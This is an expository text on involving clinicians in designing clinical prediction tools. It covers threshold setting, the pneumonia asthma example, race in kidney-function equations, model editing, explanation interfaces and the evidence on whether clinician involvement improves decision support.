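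Suppose a panel of ward staff is asked how many needless checks are as bad as one missed case. Their answers range from 2 to 50 at first and from 4 to 19 by the end. Answers of 4 and 19 correspond to alert thresholds of 20% and 5%. The remaining disagreement is useful because the team can count the alerts at both thresholds and show the staff what each would mean on a night shift. Oneto and Chicco warn that perfect consensus is rare and recommend a transparent process that records and justifies the trade-offs, so that discussion doesn't go on forever.

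### True in the data, unsafe in use

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, and Caruana and colleagues report that one of these was a problem because it assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying.

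Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Using a model that had learned this pattern to decide whom to admit could have led hospitals to withhold the care that lowered these patients' risk.

Exposing the problem requires asking whether the pattern would still hold once the model changed who got which treatment, and that takes someone who knows how hospitals treat these patients. Refitting would not have exposed it, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that treats asthma as protective should do slightly better on them than one that doesn't.

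The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team decided against using the networks on patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing that variable, but it couldn't see what else the networks had learned. They might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment. The team chose logistic regression because anyone could see the asthma coefficient and change it.

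Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible but still readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. This time readability did not reduce performance, as the model had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause but would investigate before changing anything.

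The readable curves also exposed a quirk in the heart rate data. The recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Apparently whoever prepared the data had entered every normal rate as 0.

### Medical-sounding but poorly supported

The history of kidney-function equations shows the opposite problem, a medical-sounding reason with little evidence behind it. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove.

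Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace how race entered the equations. Researchers developing an equation in 1999 found that Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants with the same measured GFR, age and sex. They attributed the higher creatinine to greater average muscle mass in Black people, and added a term that raised the estimate for Black patients by about 20%. The studies they cited for this explanation had flaws such as convenience samples and unvalidated measures of muscle. Study staff had also assigned race themselves, probably from skin colour. A 2009 equation kept a race term, reduced to 15.9%, again with muscle mass as part of the explanation.

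The race term affected care because American patients can join the kidney transplant waiting list when their result falls to 20. A Black patient whose result was 18 without the term had a result of 20.9 with it. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, a cohort study of Black patients with kidney disease, found that their results fell below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner without the term.

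The muscle explanation could have been tested from the start. If it is right, the race term should almost disappear once the equation includes measures of muscle. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, tested this in 1,248 adults with kidney disease, 458 of whom identified as Black. After they added measures of body composition and the creatinine in patients' urine, the race term fell only from 12.8% to 8.7%. Muscle and related factors explained about a third of the difference.

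The result is not entirely settled. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study, cites another analysis of the same American cohort in which adjusting for body composition cut the correction from 20% to 3.3%. Genetics may also contribute, since *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links such variants to higher creatinine. But according to Mohottige and colleagues, the correction substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe.

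A choice made for a poor reason can't always simply be reversed. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2009 equation with two alternatives in 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median errors in ml per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
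|---|---|---|
| With the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Race term deleted, the rest unchanged | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race term put the whole error on Black patients, and refitting the equation split it between Black patients and others. The gap between the groups was 7.6 either way, compared with 3.2 for the original equation. Measuring cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter, was a better solution. Levels of this protein hardly differed between Black and other participants with the same GFR. In Hsu's study, an equation using cystatin C without race was about as accurate for Black participants as the creatinine equation with race. Inker and colleagues got their best race-free results by combining creatinine and cystatin C.

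In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that laboratories switch immediately to the refitted creatinine equation and called for wider use of cystatin C. It had considered 26 approaches, heard from patients and clinicians, and weighed accuracy, the consequences for care, the availability of tests and the diversity of the patients whose data were used to develop each equation.

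In *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, Williams (2023) argues in defense of the old formulas that they led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. Williams also objects that under the new race-free equation, a projected 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose their diagnosis of kidney disease. Inker's results support part of this objection, because with creatinine alone the race-free equation treats the groups less alike. The results don't support the muscle explanation, though, and using cystatin C avoids most of the problem.

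### Editing a model by hand

If a clinician finds a pattern like the asthma one, the team can drop the variable and refit the model. But a related variable, such as wheezing, may then take over part of the effect. Clinicians can also change the fitted model directly, which is called model editing.

This works best with a generalized additive model, the kind Caruana and colleagues used. In its basic form, it replaces each coefficient in a logistic regression with a curve:

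log(p / (1 - p)) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ...

Here f1 might be the curve for age, showing how much each age adds to or subtracts from the risk score. Because the model only adds the curves together, a clinician can inspect and change one curve without altering the others.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for this called GAM Changer. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, set it to zero, or make it only rise or only fall while changing it as little as possible. In the pneumonia model, the team set the effect of asthma to zero. The model also rated patients over 100 as safer than much younger ones, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004. Of the 28 patients affected, the model now wrongly classed two who survived as high-risk.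 The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer.

A second model, built from the records of 26,564 children, predicted which of them should receive treatment for sepsis. Its risk estimate rose with fever but dipped between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C). A doctor on the team suspected that staff had been waiting to see whether drugs would bring the fever down, and flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't underestimate these children's risk.

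The doctor considered two edits to the breathing-rate curve. Replacing it with a straight line would have removed its bumps, but also its plateau at moderately fast rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who rarely need sepsis treatment. The doctor therefore chose the edit that only stopped the curve from falling. This is a good clinical justification because it includes an alternative and a reason for rejecting it.

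Editing a model can let opinion override evidence. One of the seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer said, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." The seven also handled the same curve differently in a practice model of loan repayments. Some thought the pattern made sense and left it alone, while others agreed but changed it anyway.

Wang and colleagues reply that the tool shows users, as they work, how each edit affects accuracy overall and for chosen groups. It records every edit with a note of the reason. Users can undo any edit and must review all of them before saving. Data scientists already override their data by dropping variables or retraining until the curves look right, and those decisions are harder to trace. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards do not prevent a user from adding bias or deliberately manipulating a model.

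The reply is convincing about transparency but less so about whether the edits are right. In the sepsis project, one doctor made the edits on a call with three researchers, and no second doctor judged the curves independently. The accuracy figures came from 5,000 of the children used to train the model. The model was also trained to predict who received treatment for sepsis, so the dip may partly reflect doctors' decisions about whom to treat. Wang and colleagues planned to follow the edited model's performance in a large hospital, which would be a much better test.

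An edit is easier to defend when clinicians can explain why the data mislead, as with asthma, than when a curve just looks odd. The sign rule in the HACHI project was also harder to defend because it removed surprising results without explaining them.

### What papers must report

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist published in 2024, lists what a paper on a clinical prediction model should report, whether the model uses regression or machine learning. Under the checklist, authors should explain why they chose their data sources, outcome, type of model, any alert threshold and any steps to make the model fairer. They should also explain why they left out any data, how they chose the initial variables and how they handled missing values.

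For the ward model, this would cover the reason for the 10% threshold. The team would not have to report that the reason came from a doctor and the nurses, or that anyone had tried 5% and 20%. The checklist has an item on patient and public involvement but no equivalent for clinicians, although it does cover the qualifications of people who judge outcomes that need interpretation.

The 1999 kidney paper stated its reason openly, but stating a reason doesn't make it a good one. Oneto and Chicco recommend logging every experimental choice so that others can audit and reproduce the work, and they warn that relying only on human judgement can be as risky as relying only on metrics. The ward team could publish its table of reasons as a supplement and add a column for the result of each test, including results that contradicted the clinicians.

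## Designing explanations and screens with clinicians

A nurse who answers the ward alert sees only a screen, not the model or the team's table of reasons. The team has to decide what to put on that screen besides the risk. An explanation is information that comes with an output and tells the user what the output is based on. Clinicians can help choose the kind of explanation, its wording and where it appears, though they often disagree with developers and with one another.

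### Six kinds of explanation

Variable contributions show how much each fact about a patient raised or lowered the estimate. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) describes SHAP, which is based on game theory, as probably the most widely used method. Suppose the average ward patient has an estimated risk of 5%. For one patient, the model's estimate is 10% from fast breathing alone, 15% from low oxygen alone and 30% from both. Fast breathing adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes after low oxygen, so SHAP gives it the average, 10. Low oxygen adds 10 or 20 points, so its average is 15. Adding both contributions to the average patient's 5% gives this patient's 30%. With more variables, SHAP averages over every possible order.

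The nurse would see two bars, with the longer one for oxygen. The bars show how the model uses the facts, so giving the patient oxygen would not necessarily lower the real risk by 15 points.

An image heatmap colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. If a model detects a collapsed lung on an X-ray, colour along the edge of the lung is reassuring, whereas colour over a chest drain is a warning sign. Even a well-placed heatmap shows the radiologist only where to look, not what the model found there.

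Other tools show the past patients who most resemble the new one. A radiologist with a puzzling brain scan might see three similar scans, each with the diagnosis that surgeons later confirmed, then judge whether the similarity matters medically or comes from something like the use of the same scanner.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in a patient's data that would have changed the model's result. On the ward, it might read, "This patient would not have triggered an alert if their oxygen level had been 94% instead of 89%."

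Some models are simple enough to read without a separate explanation, like HACHI's five yes/no questions about a child's head injury. When a model is too complex for that, software can fit a small decision tree that imitates it for patients like the one in question. The tree doesn't always match the complex model, though the trees that Bergomi and colleagues tested gave the same answer in 48 of 50 cases.

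A tool can also show how uncertain its estimate is. An estimated risk of 10% is more reliable if the model learned from thousands of similar patients than if it learned from six. The screen might show a range of 8% to 12% in the first case and 2% to 35% in the second.

### From watching the work to revising the screen

Researchers in Dresden followed the usual design steps for a tool that recommends ventilator settings in intensive care. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) report the first round, which did not depend on the choice of algorithm, in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*.

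The first step is to study how clinicians work, ideally by watching them. In one project that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, a Danish team did fieldwork and held design workshops with cardiologists before building a tool to predict dangerous heart rhythms. In Dresden, the researchers analyzed the setting and established that the tool would run on a tablet beside the ventilator's own monitor, and that its users would include nurses with the authority to change ventilator settings. A team that talked only to doctors might have designed the wrong screen, because the nurses later rejected much of what the doctors liked.

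The team next makes rough sketches, on paper or as simple screen images without working software. These take little effort to make, so a team can offer many and discard most. The Dresden researchers put sketches of 17 kinds of explanation into a questionnaire. Future users kept five, which did not include counterfactuals: the tool's certainty, a warning about unusual input values, a list of the data the tool had received, variable contributions, and simplified rules that approximated the model.

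Showing clinicians sketches also brings out details they may not mention in an interview. Van Dort and colleagues, an American team, showed 21 doctors and nurses five displays for a tool that predicts deaths in children's intensive care. The staff wanted the risk as a percentage, more than one graph, and a sign of which way a trend was going.

Working with clinicians sometimes reveals a need that has little to do with AI. In *Perceptions of an AI-based clinical decision support tool for prescribing*, d'Elia, Morris and colleagues (2025) showed 15 prescribers in English primary care a mock-up of a tool that compares medicines for patients with several long-term conditions. Clinicians, a software engineer and a group of patients and carers had already revised the mock-up several times. The sample patient had diabetes, heart disease, obesity and high blood pressure, and now also had depression.

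Prescribers liked seeing the number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a medicine for one to benefit. One GP wanted a box showing what would happen if the doctor did nothing, because patients who see a 3% risk of death may not realise that every choice carries some risk. Several prescribers thought the most useful part was a short summary of the patient's record, which takes a long time to put together from the existing software.

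In a think-aloud test, a clinician works through realistic cases on a prototype while saying whatever comes to mind. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) used the method with ten oncologists and a tool that predicts lung cancer relapse, because it draws out judgements without leading questions. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 doctors in specialist training got used to the interface, were shown different kinds of AI information while making sepsis decisions for four patients, and then answered questions, all in a video call of 30 to 45 minutes.

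Bergomi and colleagues ran two such sessions at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, with models that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. The researcher spoke only if the doctor fell silent for about ten seconds. Both doctors averaged 17 seconds on the SHAP bars, 20 to 30 seconds on a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) and over 30 seconds on a decision tree. These timings are rough because talking slows people down, but the doctors' comments help to interpret them. The emergency doctor liked the tree, although it took the longest to read, because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. The doctors often skipped the network because they found it hard to understand.

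The last step is to revise the design and test it again. The Dresden researchers built a more realistic version with two screens. The first showed the recommendation, its certainty as a traffic light and a percentage, and any warning about unusual inputs. A button led to the other three explanations. Four resident doctors walked through it together, and the researchers made small changes. Four nurses then did the same in a separate session, so that the doctors would not influence them.

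The doctors suggested renaming the "outlier warning" an "input warning", because clinicians might think "outlier" referred to a patient's abnormal result. The nurses wanted to acknowledge warnings and correct wrong values by hand. When there was nothing to warn about, the doctors wanted the screen to say so, while the nurses wanted the space left empty.

The doctors objected most strongly to the simplified rules. Three of the four found them easy to understand, but all four thought them unsuitable for clinical work because inexperienced staff might learn unvalidated rules. One wrote "False security." The researchers then left the rules out of the nurses' session. The objection was a good one, but it came from only four doctors, all already involved in the project, and the nurses never judged the rules.

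Few teams go through the whole sequence. Of the 11 projects that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, four tested a rough sketch before building a detailed version. Another four compared different kinds of explanation with users, but these were not the four that involved clinicians from the start. The teams that involved clinicians longest may therefore have been refining a kind of explanation that clinicians had never chosen.

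### What radiologists ask for

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, asked a broader group about imaging models in general. They gave a 30-question survey to 26 radiologists and 20 residents (trainees) at hospitals in one metropolitan area. About half of the 46 had no significant experience with machine learning. Nearly all (44) explain their own diagnoses to colleagues by pointing to important features of the image, and the group wanted much the same from a model.

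| What would make a model explainable | Senior radiologists | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| It bases its prediction on relevant features | 86% | 70% |
| It provides heatmaps | 79% | 65% |
| It uses radiology's standard scoring systems | 86% | 0% |

Both groups also chose written explanations and representative cases. Counterfactuals came last, at 33% overall.

The last row of the table is puzzling because residents presumably learn standard scoring systems early. These are shared scales such as BI-RADS, which grades how suspicious a breast image looks. Residents may not think of a score as an explanation, or the survey's label ("Standardized Radiological Terminology and Classification Systems") may have put them off. With about 14 senior radiologists and 20 residents, the percentages are rough, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

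Of the 46 respondents, 42 called explainability a necessary condition for trusting a model, yet most said they could still use a model without it if it consistently matched radiologists. If a model contradicted their own diagnosis, 16 of the residents and 10 of the senior radiologists said they would study its explanation, and only three respondents said they would dismiss the model outright. Explanations may therefore matter most when a model and a radiologist disagree.

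Ketabi and colleagues use these answers to derive guidelines for four stages of a project. When framing the problem, developers should define the task with radiologists, use varied patient data and show images before and after processing. During training, they should explain their technical choices, for example by removing one part of the model at a time and reporting the effect. They should also add standard scores to heatmaps and text. Next, they should evaluate the explanations. Finally, they should revise them repeatedly and give radiologists a way to correct the model's predictions.

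The evaluation stage has four criteria. An explanation should agree with medical knowledge, which developers can check by measuring how much a heatmap overlaps the area a radiologist outlined. It should be faithful, so that altering a highlighted area changes the model's performance. It should be stable across scanners, and it should help radiologists do the task better.

A faithful explanation can conflict with medical knowledge. If a model detects collapsed lungs by looking for drains, a faithful heatmap highlights the drain and overlaps poorly with the radiologist's outline, which exposes the fault. But the guidelines also suggest training the model to maximise the overlap, which could produce a heatmap that looks right while the model still uses the drain. Developers who do this should check faithfulness again afterwards. Some of the guidelines also go beyond the survey. For instance,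 the preference for large models that combine images with text is based on technical arguments, and no respondent compared such models with others.

### Advice and performance figures

Between August and November 2024, a Dutch team, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts who develop, evaluate or introduce health tools. They published two analyses of the interviews, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* in March 2026 and *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* in November.

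In the November analysis, Mingels and colleagues report that clinicians cared most about how to interpret an output and what to do next. They wanted to know a tool's limits, which patients it suited and how much weight to give it against their own judgement. The AI experts emphasised performance figures and technical settings. One expert said that doctors know a higher AUC is better and that 0.5 is random, but that most probably assume the figure applies equally to every patient.

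Clinicians did want numbers, though. In the March analysis, they asked Mingels and colleagues for the size and origin of the training data, the patients it excluded, and the sensitivity and specificity at the relevant threshold. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 is still poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question. Some also wanted to know when a result was good enough to act on.

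For the ward warning, a developer might therefore write "AUC 0.85". A nurse might prefer a message that is based on the same test data but that they can act on, such as "About 3 in 10 patients with this alert go to intensive care within 12 hours. Check breathing and oxygen now. Not tested on patients in palliative care."

Other interviews suggest that the difference depends partly on the decision being made. Ercia, Yip and colleagues (2026), in *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England*, interviewed 18 people about a tool that predicts liver and kidney problems during chemotherapy. These participants did ask for evidence of sensitivity, specificity and validity. They were discussing whether their service should adopt the tool, and people making that decision need performance figures more than a nurse responding to an alert does.

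In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed 112 developers and clinicians who were designing an intensive care tool together. The developers wanted to be able to interpret the model, while the clinicians wanted to judge whether its result was clinically plausible. A display of variable contributions might therefore satisfy the developers but leave a doctor unsure whether the result made sense for a particular patient.

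The Dutch groups also differed over safeguards. Some AI experts proposed software that refuses to make a prediction for a patient outside the tool's intended scope, or shows a pop-up. Some clinicians thought they could judge the scope themselves, and others expected staff to tire of pop-ups and ignore them.

One clinician described entering an age of 70 for a particularly fit 80-year-old to see how a fitter patient would respond to treatment. Mingels and colleagues treat such improvised counterfactuals as a way for clinicians to learn how a tool behaves. Basing treatment on the result is risky because nobody has tested whether fit 80-year-olds do as well as average 70-year-olds. But if many clinicians do this, developers learn that the model needs a measure of fitness.

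The interviews also covered three existing ways to document a model: Model Facts, Model Card and the TRIPOD checklist. Participants most liked the first page of Model Facts, which is a short summary in the style of a medicine label. They liked the more technical Model Card least, and thought none of the three was enough alone. Everyone saw the three in the same order, which may have affected the ranking. All eight clinicians worked in specialist centres and had used AI before, and 18 others had declined to take part. Busier or less interested clinicians might therefore want even less on the screen.

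### Why needs vary by role and task

In Dresden, the doctors chose the most detailed list of input data, with each value and the time of its measurement. The nurses chose the shortest version, and one wrote "More is less." The nurses also understood variable contributions but doubted that they would use them in daily work. The two groups do different jobs, but familiarity may also explain part of the difference, because the doctors had taken part in earlier stages of the project and the nurses were seeing the tool for the first time.

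In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a qualitative study, a senior nurse said that junior staff need explanations most because they are still learning. In the radiology survey, however, senior doctors asked for a wider range of explanations than residents did. A junior nurse may use an explanation to learn what to look for, while a senior radiologist may use it to check the model's work, which takes more evidence.

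The explanation clinicians want also depends on the task. Another nurse in the same study thought that a tool for allocating beds needs less explanation than one for diagnosing pneumonia, which staff can confuse with chronic lung disease. Radiologists had little interest in counterfactuals, but *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of 21 qualitative studies, found that clinicians valued tools that let them explore the effects of possible treatments. The difference is probably that a radiologist can't change the scan, whereas an intensive care doctor can change a drug dose. But the doctor needs a model that estimates the effect of changing the dose, because an ordinary counterfactual shows only how the prediction would change.

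Preferences also differ between specialties. In Pavia, infectious disease doctors preferred SHAP in 72% of their ratings, while emergency doctors preferred SHAP in 44% and the tree in 36%. The emergency doctors' liking for flowcharts may explain the difference, but there were only five doctors in each group.

A common solution is to put the essentials first and the detail behind a button, as in Dresden. Perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, helped design a tool through interviews, feedback on prototypes and usability tests. The resulting guidelines, in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, recommend decision trees with layers of detail and letting users adjust thresholds, alerts and the amount of explanation. This layered design only works if the first layer is complete enough. The Dresden nurses would mostly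 stay on the first screen, so that screen has to show when a blood result is missing and makes the recommendation unreliable.

### The Geneva workshops

These studies mostly asked about one tool or one profession, but Geneva University Hospitals set out to learn what a whole hospital community needs to know about AI before accepting it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes six one-hour workshops, each using the results of the one before. The organisers selected 31 of 44 applicants: 11 health professionals, four software developers, four administrative and two communications staff, one researcher, six patients, carers or parents, and three medical students. Four more people joined from the fourth workshop, and 20 to 29 people attended each time.

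The participants worked in mixed groups of about five to ten. They judged indicators, which were things a hospital could disclose or guarantee, such as the model's confidence or a log of its use.

| Workshop | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploration | Answered seven open questions on sticky notes, then discussed them | 275 comments, which three researchers sorted into ten themes |
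| 2. Priorities | Sorted 26 possible indicators into essential, useful and accessory | 18 indicators |
| 3. Scenarios | Rated the risk, and the least transparency they would accept, in five uses of AI | A minimum for each indicator and use |
| 4. Briefing | Heard a talk of up to 20 minutes on how AI explanations work and fail, then rated the same uses again | Almost the same ratings |
| 5. Law | Questioned lawyers about liability, consent and medical secrecy | Legal limits and wording for the proposals |
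| 6. Solutions | Voted on whether concrete proposals were satisfactory, needed rework or were unacceptable | 79 of 151 accepted, and two indicators added to make 20 |

The researchers did not define transparency at the start, so that participants would raise their own concerns. This was sensible, because 13 of the 29 people who answered the first questionnaire had never come across the idea of AI transparency. For the second workshop, the researchers took candidate indicators from outside documents, including the EU AI Act, which they compared with the themes from the first workshop. Participants had to judge each indicator's importance without considering its feasibility.

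The chance to ask for human review of an automated decision ranked highest, with 84% rating it essential. Explaining the deciding factors, documenting the training data and stating the model's confidence followed, at 68% each. Only 4% rated environmental impact essential. No explanation can meet the top priority, because human review requires hospital staff with the time and authority to do it.

The ranking depends on the question, though. When participants later set a minimum for each indicator on a scale of 1 to 10, confidence (8.66) and deciding factors (8.56) scored slightly higher than human review (8.24).

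The scenarios ran from informing a patient to influencing treatment. These are the average minimums after the briefing:

| Use of AI | Least transparency participants would accept (1 to 10) |
|---|---|
| A chatbot answers a patient's questions about symptoms or care | 6.54 |
| A tool summarises documents for a clinician | 7.18 |
| A tool decides who is seen first | 7.44 |
| A tool proposes a diagnosis | 7.68 |
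| A tool recommends treatment | 7.71 |

Participants demanded more transparency as the tool's influence grew, but most of the increase came among the least influential uses, and the difference between diagnosis and treatment was negligible. Individual answers typically varied by two to four points around the average. Participants considered triage the riskiest use, although they demanded more transparency for diagnosis and treatment. Their worries also differed by use. They feared that clinicians would lose skills by relying on summaries, and that an early suggested diagnosis would make it harder to consider others.

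The briefing raised the average for each scenario by at most 0.25 points. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that teaching people about AI is no substitute for building transparency into the system, but they warn that a longer or different course might have had more effect. Participants had rated the same list one workshop earlier, and some may have repeated their earlier ratings.

In the last workshop, participants accepted 79 of the 151 proposals as they stood, marked 44 for discussion and 26 for rework, and rejected two, including one to record AI involvement in the prescription or care plan. Proposals for a right to speak to a person did worse in the highest-risk scenarios because participants doubted that the hospital could deliver it there.

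These findings come from volunteers at one hospital, who were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues. Only about a third of the original panel were health professionals, so the 84% figure does not describe clinicians alone. Participants stated what they would require of a tool, but nobody observed whether meeting those requirements changed how they used one. Bjelogrlic and colleagues therefore present the sequence of workshops as the part worth reusing. It takes 120 to 174 hours of participants' time in total, and they did not compare it with a quicker method, such as a single survey.

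### Preferring an explanation and deciding well

A serious worry with all these methods is that clinicians may choose explanations that are pleasant to use but don't help them decide. In the Pavia study, Bergomi and colleagues gave ten doctors ten real cases each, with the model's prediction and all three kinds of explanation. Overall, the doctors liked SHAP best, and it was also the quickest to read. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half of all predictions were wrong. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

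That looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, but the study cannot show that the explanations caused it. No doctor judged the cases without explanations, and each gave a verdict only after seeing all three. The study also counted a prediction as wrong when it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, when they may have sent home patients who needed a bed. Some of these cases were probably borderline, so agreeing with the model on them could be reasonable.

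Clinicians don't always trust simple explanations. *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), another Dutch interview study, suggests that scores for the importance of each variable can be hard to believe because they are so simple. The Dresden doctors rejected rules that they found easy to follow, and one asked what consequences anyone should draw from variable contributions. Clinicians can thus judge more than whether they like a display, but they can't tell by looking at it whether it will help them notice a wrong prediction. In a randomised trial that Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite, biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this.

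A design team can test this before launch. The ward team might give nurses 20 old cases, including several where the model was wrong, and ask them to decide on each case before and after seeing the output. Some nurses would see only the predicted risk, and others would also see an explanation. The team would count how often each group corrected a mistake and how often it changed a right decision to a wrong one. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation. If the version nurses like best leads them to follow more wrong predictions, the team should choose another and ask the nurses to help make it easier to read.

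## Whether involvement makes tools more useful

The ward team can test screens on old cases to find out which one leads nurses to the right decision, but this won't show whether the finished tool will help patients or whether working with the nurses improved it. Researchers often recommend involving clinicians on the assumption that it improves tools. There is little evidence for this, and most of it comes from trials of older systems that applied fixed rules.

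### Four things to measure

A tool is fully useful if staff use it, follow its correct advice and change the patient's care as a result, and if the patient then does better. Each step depends on the one before, so losses at each step compound.

In the ward example, 40 of every 1,000 patients trigger a correct alert. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that clinicians used such systems in about 34% of the cases where they could have. At that rate, nurses would respond to the alerts for about 14 of the 40 patients. If doctors then change the treatment of half of those, and the change helps one in five, the tool helps one or two patients in every 1,000. If the design team worked with the nurses until they responded twice as often, the tool would help about three. A trial that counted only deaths would almost certainly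 miss the effect of that doubling.

The steps also need different evidence. System logs show whether anyone opened an alert, and charts show whether treatment changed. Someone has to judge afterwards whether the advice was right. To find out whether patients did better, researchers need a comparable group of patients treated without the tool.

Getting clinicians to follow a tool's advice does not by itself make the tool useful. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial of an alert that warned prescribers against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic. The alert was hard to override, and prescribers abandoned the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist phoned them instead. The investigators stopped the trial because the alert had delayed treatment that four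 patients needed.

### The direct evidence

For *Does Involving Clinicians in Decision Support Development Facilitate System Use Over Time?* (2023), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues found 23 hospital studies that described both how clinicians had helped develop a decision support system and how staff received or used it after launch. The studies, published between 2007 and March 2022, covered systems including alerts, dashboards and ready-made sets of orders. Clinicians' involvement ranged from usability tests to regular design meetings.

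None of the 23 studies compared a system built with clinicians to one built without them, or one form of involvement to another. The review could not compare systems built with and without clinicians either, because it included only systems that clinicians had helped develop. Newton and colleagues therefore concluded that they could not determine the effect of involvement on acceptance or use.

Only two studies commented on the effect of involvement. Pirnejad and colleagues reported that involvement in a chemotherapy ordering system gave clinicians a shared sense of ownership, and that quick rounds of changes in the first year helped keep them using it. Bersani and colleagues thought that too little early and continuing contact had held back acceptance of a patient safety dashboard. Both accounts are plausible, but they are researchers' interpretations of particular projects.

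Ten of the 23 studies reported that ease of use helped acceptance, and eight of those ten collected their data within a year of launch. Clinicians still complained about displays, poor fit with their work and irrelevant recommendations, both soon after launch and years later. Involvement doesn't guarantee a tool that suits its users, but these studies can't show whether the complaints would have been worse without it.

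As in Rambach's review, the papers gave few details about clinician involvement. Thirteen named the kinds of clinician involved, six described their role, and four reported how often they took part.

### What the trials tested

Many more studies have tested whether decision support works at all. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials, with 1.2 million patients, that compared care with and without an on-screen system. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, which would take a typical control group from about 39% to about 45%.

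The effect on health was much smaller. In the 30 trials that counted clinical results, such as reaching a blood pressure target or avoiding a blood clot, the median improvement was 0.3 points. But improvements in recommended care varied far more between trials than chance would explain. A quarter of the trials improved it by 10 points or more, and one by 62 points. If clinician involvement explained why some systems worked better than others, reviews of this kind should be able to detect it.

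They usually look for such causes with meta-regression, which compares the results of trials with and without a given feature. The method is observational even when every trial is randomised, because nobody randomly decided which systems would have the feature. The systems that have it may therefore differ from the others in many ways besides that feature.

Consultation with users was one of the features Kwan and colleagues examined. Only seven of the 122 trials tested a system developed that way. Their average improvement was 0.1 points larger than that of the other 115, with a 95% interval from 7.3 points smaller to 7.5 points larger. Since the average system gained only 5.8 points, the data are compatible with consultation eliminating the whole gain or more than doubling it. Thirty-five trials tested systems designed specifically with users' workflow in mind, and these did 1.2 points better,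 which could also be chance.

Roshanov and colleagues had more trials with user involvement to work with, as developers had consulted local users in about 30 of their 162 trials. They classed a system as effective if it significantly improved the trial's main outcome, or at least half of its outcomes when there was no single main one. Developers had consulted users in 19% of the trials with an effective system and 18% of those with an ineffective one. The odds of success were 1.11 times as high with consultation, but the confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 2.48. They also recorded only consultation about the recommendations, so a system whose screens nurses had designed might not count.

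Kouri and colleagues' 34% average for use came from 55 studies. They recorded 52 features of each system, including whether the team had consulted local users, analysed the workflow, asked users beforehand what they needed, and formally tested usability. None of these four appeared in the final statistical model. Two other features were associated with significantly higher use: formally checking that the patient data behind the advice were available and accurate, and tackling different obstacles to the recommended care, such as the cost of a medicine.

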